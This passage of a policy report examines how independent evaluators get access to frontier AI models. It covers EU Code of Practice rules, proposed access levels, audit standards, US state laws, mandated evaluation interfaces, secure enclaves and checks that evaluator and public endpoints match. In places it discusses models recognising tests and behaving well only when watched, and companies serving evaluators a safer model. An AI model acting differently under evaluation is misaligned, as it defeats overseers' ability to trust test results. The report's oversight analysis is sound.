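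Measure 3.5 covers models already on the market, and its wording is firmer. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

1. The most capable version on the market for the risk in question.
2. That version's reasoning traces, if available.
3. The corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with its reasoning traces if available.

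The Code doesn't define "available", so a company that shows customers only summaries could claim that it makes no full trace available. That reading seems strained, because the company has the full text and the same measure separately mentions monitoring "hidden chains-of-thought" as something outsiders can't otherwise see. The list omits log probabilities, gradients and activations, so this measure gives evaluators no claim to them after release.

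Companies can provide the access through an API, at a secure site, on their own hardware or by publishing the weights. The Code lists these ways to provide access but does not specify what testers must be able to do with it. An API that returned full reasoning traces but rejected prefills and fixed the temperature could still satisfy the measure. None of this specifies an evaluation-enabling interface, meaning access that a provider offers so that testers can run a particular class of tests.

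The measure also bars companies from retaliating against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. Suspending an account because its owner sent harmful prompts as part of a test would probably count as retaliation. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

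These protections apply to the evaluators a company selects. The company has to publish its selection criteria, but a researcher who doesn't meet them remains an ordinary customer.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

A company doesn't have to involve external evaluators, before or after release, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this judgement separately for each type of risk. It has to satisfy three conditions:

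- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It knows of no difference between the models that would be likely to increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

A developer might fully assess its largest model and then release a smaller, cheaper one. If the smaller model does no better on quick tests of hacking skill, the developer could treat it as similarly safe with respect to cyberattacks and skip the outside evaluation of that risk. The developer might still need outside evaluators for another risk, such as manipulation. This exemption is most useful for smaller models, because the newest flagship models will often score too high to qualify. Smaller models can have very many users, and some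 of their cells in a public matrix could stay blank because no outside evaluator received the necessary access.

The exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on nearly identical models, and companies must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. But equal scores on tests of ability don't show that two models are equally prone to harmful behavior. The third condition covers such differences only if the company knows of them or has reason to suspect them. The reference model also needn't have gone through the Code's assessment if it was on sale before the chapter was published in July 2025 and the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

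Before release, a company is also excused if it can't find qualified evaluators. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" more concrete. The Code distinguishes "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, and they matched a level of access to each:

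| Level | What testers can do with the model | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Query the model, its helpful-only version and copies saved during training; read full reasoning traces; turn classifiers on and off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2, grey-box | Also fine-tune on their own data, change how the model samples, read log probabilities and see the classifiers' responses | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
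| 3, white-box | Also read and change activations, gradients and logits; fine-tune with a custom training objective; inspect the classifiers directly | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Each level also gives evaluators more information. At level 1, for instance, they learn the system prompt and which dangerous topics the training data included. At level 2, they learn in detail how the company ran its own tests, and at level 3 they can read the full internal reports and transcripts.

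The case for level 1 as a minimum combines several parts of the Code. Measure 3.5 already gives evaluators reasoning traces and less-protected model versions after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies should probably provide the same access before release, because the costs and security risks would be similar. This reading is sensible, although they accept that the Code allows others.

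They consider level 2 "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today". Companies could provide it through an API without handing over the weights, and could limit leaks with confidentiality agreements and other measures. They conclude that this level of access is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Elsewhere, though, they warn that grey-box access is riskier than black-box access, because log probabilities can reveal a model's architecture and leaked fine-tuning methods could help attackers. So their conclusion depends on the safeguards working.

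Their evidence that level 2 is the current state of the art is also dated. The examples they cite of companies offering fine-tuning, adjustable sampling and log probabilities come from 2022 and 2023, and many newer public APIs are more restrictive. Level 2 remains technically feasible, since a company could still set up a separate endpoint for evaluators, but it is harder to call level 2 normal practice at the frontier. Level 3 would be new for closed models, because Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator piloting white-box access on one.

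Even a company that provided everything listed under level 2 could be unable to support TruthfulQA or a prefill robustness test as designed. Level 2 includes the log probabilities of output tokens but not those of text in the prompt, and none of the levels lists prefill, native tool calling or forced tool choice. Testers could reconstruct likelihood scores from the full logits available at level 3.

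### Standards for evaluators and auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. Its first version sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists that version as updated in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) names METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio among the forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

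As Charnock and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. If the test measures resistance to prefill attacks, for example, the evaluator needs prefill, even if no list of required features mentions it. AEF-1 also recommends fine-tuning access for models that customers can fine-tune, and sharing relevant information such as system prompts, internal results and known vulnerabilities. It binds only those who adopt it. Its general access rule is less likely to become outdated than a list of features, but it gives evaluators and developers more to argue about.

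*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. These measure how much confidence an audit justifies, so they don't correspond to the three access levels. The paper recommends the first level, which represents the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second is a near-term goal for the leading companies and would involve more non-public information, less reliance on what the company tells the auditor, and an examination of risks across the whole organisation. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

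Auditors at these levels would examine training processes, the use of computing power and governance records as well as the model, and would interview staff. Their access to model internals would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. To account for unannounced changes to a model, each finding under the proposal would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they no longer applied. Automated checks would monitor the API for changes in behaviour.

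Agreement between these proposals is weaker evidence of a consensus than it seems, because they share contributors. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood contributed to both the access levels and *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Conrad Stosz, the lead author of AEF-1, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In May 2026, the British defence think tank RUSI held a meeting of around 40 experts. Its report on the meeting, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, described access arrangements as fragmented, with no shared operational definition of access.

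### Guidance for people who run tests

Government guidance on evaluation mostly covers how testers should use the access they have. The main international example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. UK AISI describes the document as the network's first guidance on best practice.

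Several of its recommendations concern features that differ between models. Evaluators should:

- record and justify their choice of temperature, top_p and top_k
- report the reasoning effort alongside the results
- name the company that served the model
- state whether safeguards were on or off, and why

These records would make altered runs easier to spot. But the document also advises testers to justify the temperature, which they can do only if they chose it. It doesn't cover what evaluators should do when an API rejects a setting, or how to report a test they couldn't run.

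It does allow evaluators comparing models to vary the prompts and settings to find each model's best performance, provided they always score outputs in the same way. By that standard, testing two models at different reasoning efforts can be fair when the question is what each can do, as long as the report makes the difference clear. It would be less fair when the question is how they behave under the same conditions.

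The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of ability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model is inclined to behave, which include most of the tests with demanding feature requirements.

The network based its advice on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and refers readers to that draft for more detail on inference settings, evaluation code and the choice of benchmarks. Both documents are voluntary advice for evaluators, and neither entitles them to anything from a developer.

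NIST's other work is unlikely to fill this gap soon. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* outlines a high-level framework that would not prescribe methods or specify technical details. A newer draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

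### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. A company can comply with the disclosure rule by reporting that none did, and the law doesn't require it to give them any technical access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly centres on published frameworks and incident reports.

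Illinois goes further with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit requirement doesn't necessarily give the auditor access to a model's features. An auditor could do much of the work of checking whether a company follows its own framework through documents and interviews, without prompting the model.

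### The instruments compared

In the table below, "required" includes commitments that bind only a voluntary code's signatories. "Silent" means the text neither requires nor recommends that developers provide the feature, even if it mentions the feature for another reason. Article 92 is marked "silent" on most features, although access to the weights would give evaluators nearly all of them.

| Instrument | Logprobs or logits | Sampling controls | Tools | Reasoning traces | Fine-tuning | Internals | Who is entitled to access |
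|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Required if requested | The Commission and its appointed experts |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Required where appropriate | Silent | Required to match expected use | Required where appropriate | Recommended | Required where appropriate | Internal teams and qualified external evaluators |
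| Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Required if available | Silent | Silent | External evaluators the company selects |
| Charnock and colleagues, level 2 | Recommended | Recommended | Silent | Recommended | Recommended | Silent (level 3 only) | No one; a proposal for external evaluators |
| AEF-1 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Recommended if customers can fine-tune | Unconfirmed | Evaluators whose agreements adopt it |
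| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Recommended, depending on the audit | No one; a proposal for independent auditors |
| International network's guidance | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | No one |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | No one |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | No one |
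| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Independent auditors from 2028, extent unconfirmed |

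## Whether standards should require interfaces for evaluation

No current rule requires developers to maintain a fixed interface for evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, but it leaves the details to what is "appropriate". A standard could be more specific. It could also address coverage gaps without mandating an interface, for example by requiring developers to produce certain results.

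### Five possible designs

| Design | Who pays | Gaps it closes | Gaps that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum features in every public API | All providers, plus customers if attackers use the features | Tests that need log probabilities, prefill, sampling settings or forced tool calls | Activations, raw traces, tests without safeguards |
| Richer endpoint for approved evaluators | Developers, plus evaluators' own security costs | Potentially almost all | Tests by anyone without approval |
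| Duty to deliver a test result by any valid method | Developers | Any test the regulator names | Tests nobody names, and doubts about comparability |
| Duty to declare missing features and untested risks | Developers, but not much | None, though readers learn why cells are blank | All of them |
| Tests that need only text in and text out | Test designers, and whoever reruns the older models | Tests that still work when scored from written answers | Probes, tampering attacks, prefill attacks and very rare answers |

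A standard could require every public API to return log probabilities for the prompt, accept a prefill, let customers set the temperature and allow forced tool calls. Outside researchers could then run TruthfulQA, a prefill robustness test and AgentHarm's forced-call attack on any commercial model without asking permission, but attackers could use the same controls. The requirement also wouldn't give models abilities they lack. A model that never learned to call tools will still do it badly even if its API accepts a list of them, and a model that always reasons might need retraining to answer well without reasoning.

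An endpoint for approved evaluators could include features that are too risky to sell, such as a helpful-only model or raw reasoning traces. Someone would have to decide which evaluators to approve. A developer might favour those who are easy to work with, while a regulator would need money and staff to vet applicants. The results would fill gaps in public tables only if evaluators were free to publish them.

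If developers had a duty to deliver results, the regulator would set a question, such as how often a model continues a harmful answer that someone else has started. The developer could open a prefill endpoint, invite evaluators to its offices or propose another method. This flexibility suits models with unusual designs, but much depends on how the standard defines a valid method. Subramonian and colleagues found that two ways of measuring misgendering gave conflicting results on a fifth of instances, so a developer with a free choice could pick the one that made its model look better. The regulator could require the developer to run both the original test and the substitute on several open-weight models and publish the differences. This would reveal a badly biased substitute, although the closed model might still behave differently from the open ones.

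A much less burdensome rule would require developers to declare the features each model lacks and the risks that nobody has tested, with reasons. Outsiders could check the list of features by sending requests, but claims about untested risks would be harder to check. California's disclosure law shows the weakness of this approach, since a company can comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. But the declaration takes so little effort that it makes sense alongside any of the other designs.

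Redesigning tests to need only text requires no cooperation from developers, and a developer couldn't block such a test without also withdrawing a basic function of its product. But researchers would have to rerun the new versions on older models to keep a comparable record, and they can't do that for models that providers have retired. Removing a feature also changes what some tests measure. A written question about honesty, for instance, doesn't measure the same thing as a probe for deception.

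### The case for a mandate

The most direct argument for requiring interfaces is that it would make models easier to compare. When one model has a prefill score and another has a blank, no statistical method can reliably recover the missing score, because the reason for the blank may be related to the score. Requiring prefill would let evaluators run the test on both models. The standard would have to define each feature closely, though. For instance, two APIs could both return log probabilities, but one might calculate them before applying the temperature setting and the other afterwards. At any temperature other than 1, the same model would then appear to have different probabilities on the two APIs.

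A mandate would also help outsiders check what companies publish. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have little bargaining power under voluntary agreements. If they ask for more access than a company wants to give, the company can withdraw without penalty. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for their next project may also hesitate to ask.

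Perhaps the strongest argument for requiring interfaces is that developers can change their APIs in ways that disrupt existing tests. When Anthropic removed prefill from its newer models, it also ended prefill tests on them. Such a change can end a series of results even if the company didn't intend to hinder testing. Without freezing the public API, a standard could, for example, require developers to keep a withdrawn control available to evaluators for a year. Evaluators would then have time to run the old and new versions of a test side by side and measure how much the change matters.

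### Objections and replies

Developers worry that richer interfaces would help others copy their models through distillation. Probabilities make distillation more efficient because they show how likely the original model rated the alternatives at every token, and reasoning traces show how it reached its answers. Carlini and colleagues showed that log probabilities can also leak a model's internal dimensions.

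The concern about distillation is well founded. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's prefix check, added later that year, targets the same practice.

But this evidence counts much more against the public minimum than against an endpoint for evaluators. By Anthropic's figures, the fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which could easily pass for normal use. An approved evaluator has a known identity and a contract, and likelihood scoring of TruthfulQA takes only several thousand requests, so a company could set a limit and notice if the evaluator exceeded it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that legal agreements could control the risk from log probabilities, and mention automatic detection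 of extraction attempts as a more speculative option. Requiring raw reasoning traces on every public API would be harder to defend, because it would give copiers what they want.

Security is a broader objection. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project. They identify seven categories of risk from outside evaluation:

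- model theft
- capability reconstruction
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence, such as an account that still works after the evaluation ends

One reply to security concerns is to match the protections to the type of access, limiting what each evaluator can reach and for how long. Charnock and colleagues give examples from other industries, including accounts that disable themselves, records of every file an auditor opens, and supervised rooms for reading documents. These measures would work better against careless evaluators than malicious ones, who could, for instance, ask a helpful-only model for help with a real cyberattack. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly written mandate could reverse the present imbalance and seriously weaken the security of the models. A standard that requires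 access should also set security requirements for evaluators.

The engineering work required is hard to estimate. Charnock and colleagues say companies may lack staff who know how to set up these safeguards, or those staff may have no time. They recommend shared protocols, to reduce negotiation, and a single person at the company to coordinate each evaluation. Many of the features already exist for some models or some evaluators. Keeping an existing feature working for a few evaluators should take less work than building it for millions of customers, but a company that changed its architecture might have to rebuild it.

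A company with 20 employees might not be able to afford a requirement that OpenAI could easily meet. A public minimum would also fit open-weight developers poorly, because some of them don't run an API. If another company hosts the model, the standard would have to say which of the two is responsible. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can already get log probabilities, prefill, sampling controls and activations, so a sensible rule would treat publishing the weights as compliance for tests that need those features.

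The obvious way to accommodate small companies is a threshold based on revenue or on how advanced the model is, though this too has opponents. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), the technology trade association CCIA objected to the draft Code's different treatment of smaller and larger developers and to mandatory third-party assessment.

The last objection is that a legal list of features would go out of date. This has already begun to happen with log probabilities, which are much less informative for reasoning models. A law written in 2023 might have required every company to provide them. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the purpose in the law and the features in a technical standard that experts revise regularly. Requiring companies to deliver results instead of features avoids the problem more completely, but brings back the argument about which methods are valid.

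### How much access does an audit need?

Any mandate has to set a level of access, and researchers disagree about how much is necessary. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum. They argue mainly that an auditor who receives a harmful answer from a system can definitely attribute it to that system, while evidence from other sources, such as a model's inner workings, is less conclusive. Black-box audits also protect trade secrets, cost less, and continue to work when a company changes how it builds its models. Auditors can run them before release and use them to test situations that haven't happened yet.

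An audit can be treated as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from an assumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The assumption works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. Suppose a rule allows a model to help with at most 1% of a defined set of harmful requests. If the law presumes that the model complies with the rule, the auditor has to prove that it doesn't. Finding 12 harmful answers to 500 requests chosen randomly from the set would be strong evidence, because a model at the 1% limit would give 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

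If the law presumes that the model breaks the rule, the developer has to prove that it complies. Even if the model gave no harmful answers, the developer would need about 300 requests to prove compliance at the usual 5% level. This burden gives the developer a reason to provide the features that the test requires. If the auditor has the burden of proof instead, a missing feature helps the developer because nobody can collect the evidence.

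"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits," by Casper and colleagues, overlaps a lot with Cen and Alur's paper, though the two seem to take opposite views. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots and often need extra information, such as log probabilities. They think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't design a new procedure around the details of every system. The disagreement is over the purpose of an audit. Black-box access may be enough to check how a product responds to a defined set of requests, but it is much weaker for finding a hidden fault or the upper limit of a dangerous ability.

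Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because models can recognise a test, sometimes without mentioning it in their reasoning. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the audit, the good behaviour still belongs to the system, as Cen and Alur argue, but it doesn't predict what the system will do for customers. An auditor with access to activations could try to suppress the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

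AI companies have generally argued for flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, described its members' practices in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. The report supports providing "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting weights and training data, and says the right access depends on the task. An assessor who repeats a company's test may need the model and the original documentation, while one who designs new tests typically needs more hands-on access and might benefit from a version with limited safety training. The report sets no requirements, so developers still decide how much access to give. It also notes that few organisations can do this work well, which is a fair argument against immediately requiring deep outside evaluation of every model.

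Microsoft argued more directly against mandatory access in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a short position paper on the Code's second draft. The paper names no author, but an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), shows that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH submitted it to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025. Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, computing budgets and engineering support on request. It preferred a range of approaches that included external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults).

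In its April follow-up, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked for external assessment to be optional and for the Code to drop its emphasis on white-box and grey-box access. It argued that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment before release only when the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and the company could find qualified assessors.

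The argument about the AI Act is about what the EU could require under it, not whether deeper access improves tests. Microsoft's alternatives would mostly leave feature gaps in place, because outside researchers and bug hunters usually work with the public product. The exemptions in the final Code resemble parts of Microsoft's requests. The Code didn't adopt the condition about internal expertise, but Microsoft signed it anyway.

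### Testing a model without handing it over

Some of the conflict over access comes from the assumption that either the developer or the evaluator has to reveal its secrets. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. Developers want to protect their weights, and evaluators want to protect their test questions, since a developer that sees the questions could train on them. The creators of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions because they didn't want to send their fully private set through a company's API.

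A secure enclave is one possible solution. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's own operating system can't read. As Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, the enclave can also produce a signed document proving that it is running the expected code, a process called attestation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how two organisations used one in 2024:

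1. Each organisation set up a server with its real asset (the model or the test questions) and an invented version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using only the invented versions.
3. The researcher submitted the code along with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it could run.
4. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and could check the enclave's attestation for themselves.
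5. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the enclave ran the test.
6. The researcher received the results, and the enclave deleted what remained and shut down.

The non-profit OpenMined ran this pilot with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a Claude model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest writing the test and agreeing on it, so faster computers wouldn't have helped much. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which most companies would want to hide.

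The first test with real confidential material came in 2026, when Google DeepMind let outsiders test a Gemini Flash-Lite model in an enclave on Google's cloud (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the audit organisation AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), lists the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the hardware as an NVIDIA H100.

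This was a considerable advance on the earlier test with GPT-2 and five questions, but it still used a small model and prepared prompts. An agent test would be harder to run this way because the agent needs tools and a simulated environment, which the enclave would have to contain or communicate with safely. Google supplied both the model and the cloud service. The attestation is meant to ensure that evaluators don't have to trust the cloud company, but some might still prefer another host.

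Enclaves can also support white-box tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, reports that the policy organisation Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with software for studying activations. The overhead was 33–38%. Trask and colleagues cite a figure below 5% for enclaves on this type of chip, but that figure excludes the activation software. Even the higher overhead would be acceptable for most evaluations.

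Privacy protects evaluators but also makes them harder to supervise, because a company that can't see their prompts can't tell whether they are asking a helpful-only model for help with a real attack. The enclave's rules could allow only scores to leave, not the model's answers, but then evaluators couldn't check the transcripts for scoring mistakes. As another solution, Bucknall and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary, a neutral organisation that would see everything and tell each side only what it needed to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control to an organisation they trusted.

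### Is the evaluators' model the same as the customers' model?

A special endpoint creates a risk that the model behind it differs from the one customers use. Some differences are intentional, such as turning off the classifiers. Others could be accidental, such as an older version of the model, a different system prompt or a compressed copy. A company could also deliberately give evaluators a safer model.

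Evaluators can separate intended from unintended differences between the special endpoint and the public one by testing in two stages. They first configure the special endpoint like the public one, with every extra feature off, and send identical prompts to both. If the results match, they turn on one feature at a time. Any change in behaviour then probably comes from that feature.

The number of prompts depends on how small a difference the evaluators want to find. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harmful answers on the two endpoints, an approximate formula is

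n = 7.84 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

This gives the number of prompts needed per endpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

| Harmful answers on one endpoint | Harmful answers on the other | Prompts needed per endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,055 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,313 |

Evaluators can find large differences with few prompts, but they need thousands to find small differences in rare behaviour. If both endpoints return log probabilities, evaluators could use the cheaper one-token method that Chauvin and colleagues developed, though a mismatch might only reflect different hardware. The comparison also works only if the company doesn't know which public requests come from evaluators, so evaluators should send them from ordinary customer accounts at unannounced times.

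Attestation could provide more direct proof. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service whose public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. If the endpoints for evaluators and customers both supplied such proof, anyone could check that they matched. The customers' service would have to run in enclaves too, which would be a much bigger change than setting up an enclave for evaluators. In the meantime, companies could give each version of a model an arbitrary identification number, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Evaluators could then say exactly which version they tested without revealing anything about it, but they would have to trust the company to use the numbers honestly.

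None of these checks fully solves evaluation awareness, because the same weights can behave differently if the prompts on one endpoint look like a test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using realistic prompts, and companies can reduce it by keeping anything that identifies the evaluators' endpoint out of the model's input.

### Lessons from car diagnostics

Car makers have faced a similar requirement since the 1996 model year, when US regulations began requiring new cars to include a standard diagnostic port, known as OBD-II. Independent garages can use the same basic scanner to read emissions faults in any make, without needing each manufacturer's own equipment, and many US states use the port for emissions inspections. Manufacturers didn't have to reveal their engine software.

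The required data covered only part of what manufacturers could read with their own tools. Massachusetts passed a right-to-repair law in 2012 to give independent garages access to more of it, and voters extended the law in 2020 to cover data that cars send wirelessly. The US rules also centred on exhaust emissions, so they didn't suit electric cars. California wrote separate data requirements for electric cars, starting with the 2026 model year. A list of required AI features would probably need similar revisions as companies moved useful information out of the required interface and new types of model appeared.

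In the Volkswagen scandal, the cars' diagnostic port didn't reveal the fraud because its data came from Volkswagen's own software. In some of the company's diesel cars, that software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the software let the cars emit up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

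Bucknall and colleagues use this case to argue for keeping test methods private, since Volkswagen could recognise the test only because it knew the procedure in detail. They add that AI developers wouldn't need such clever software, because they usually know when an evaluation is taking place and control the model throughout. Given how the researchers caught Volkswagen, a required interface would need regular, unannounced tests of the ordinary product alongside it.

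### Lessons from open banking

In 2017, the UK's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build a common API and pay for the body that wrote its standard. Only regulated companies could use the API to read account data and make payments, and they needed the customer's permission. A special endpoint for testing AI models could likewise be open only to approved evaluators.

The order worked, but slowly. Five of the nine banks missed the January 2018 deadline for at least some accounts, and the number of users didn't pass ten million until 2024. The EU also required banks to let other companies connect, but it didn't impose a single API. Banks followed different standards, and the companies complained about uneven quality and the cost of supporting so many versions. AI evaluators would have the same trouble if a law required developers to provide "log probabilities" but let each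 one define the term.

An AI standard could borrow a clause from EU banking rules that took effect in 2019. If a bank built a separate interface for other companies, it had to be as available and perform as well as the one the bank's own customers used. Unless the bank had an exemption, those companies could use the customer interface when the separate one failed. An equivalent clause would require the evaluators' endpoint to run the same version of the model as the public product, at a similar speed. It would also let evaluators test the public product without losing their accounts if the endpoint stopped working. Enforcement would be harder than in banking, where somebody complains when an API fails and a payment doesn't arrive. An evaluation endpoint that runs a slightly different model still returns plausible answers, so the evaluators may never notice.
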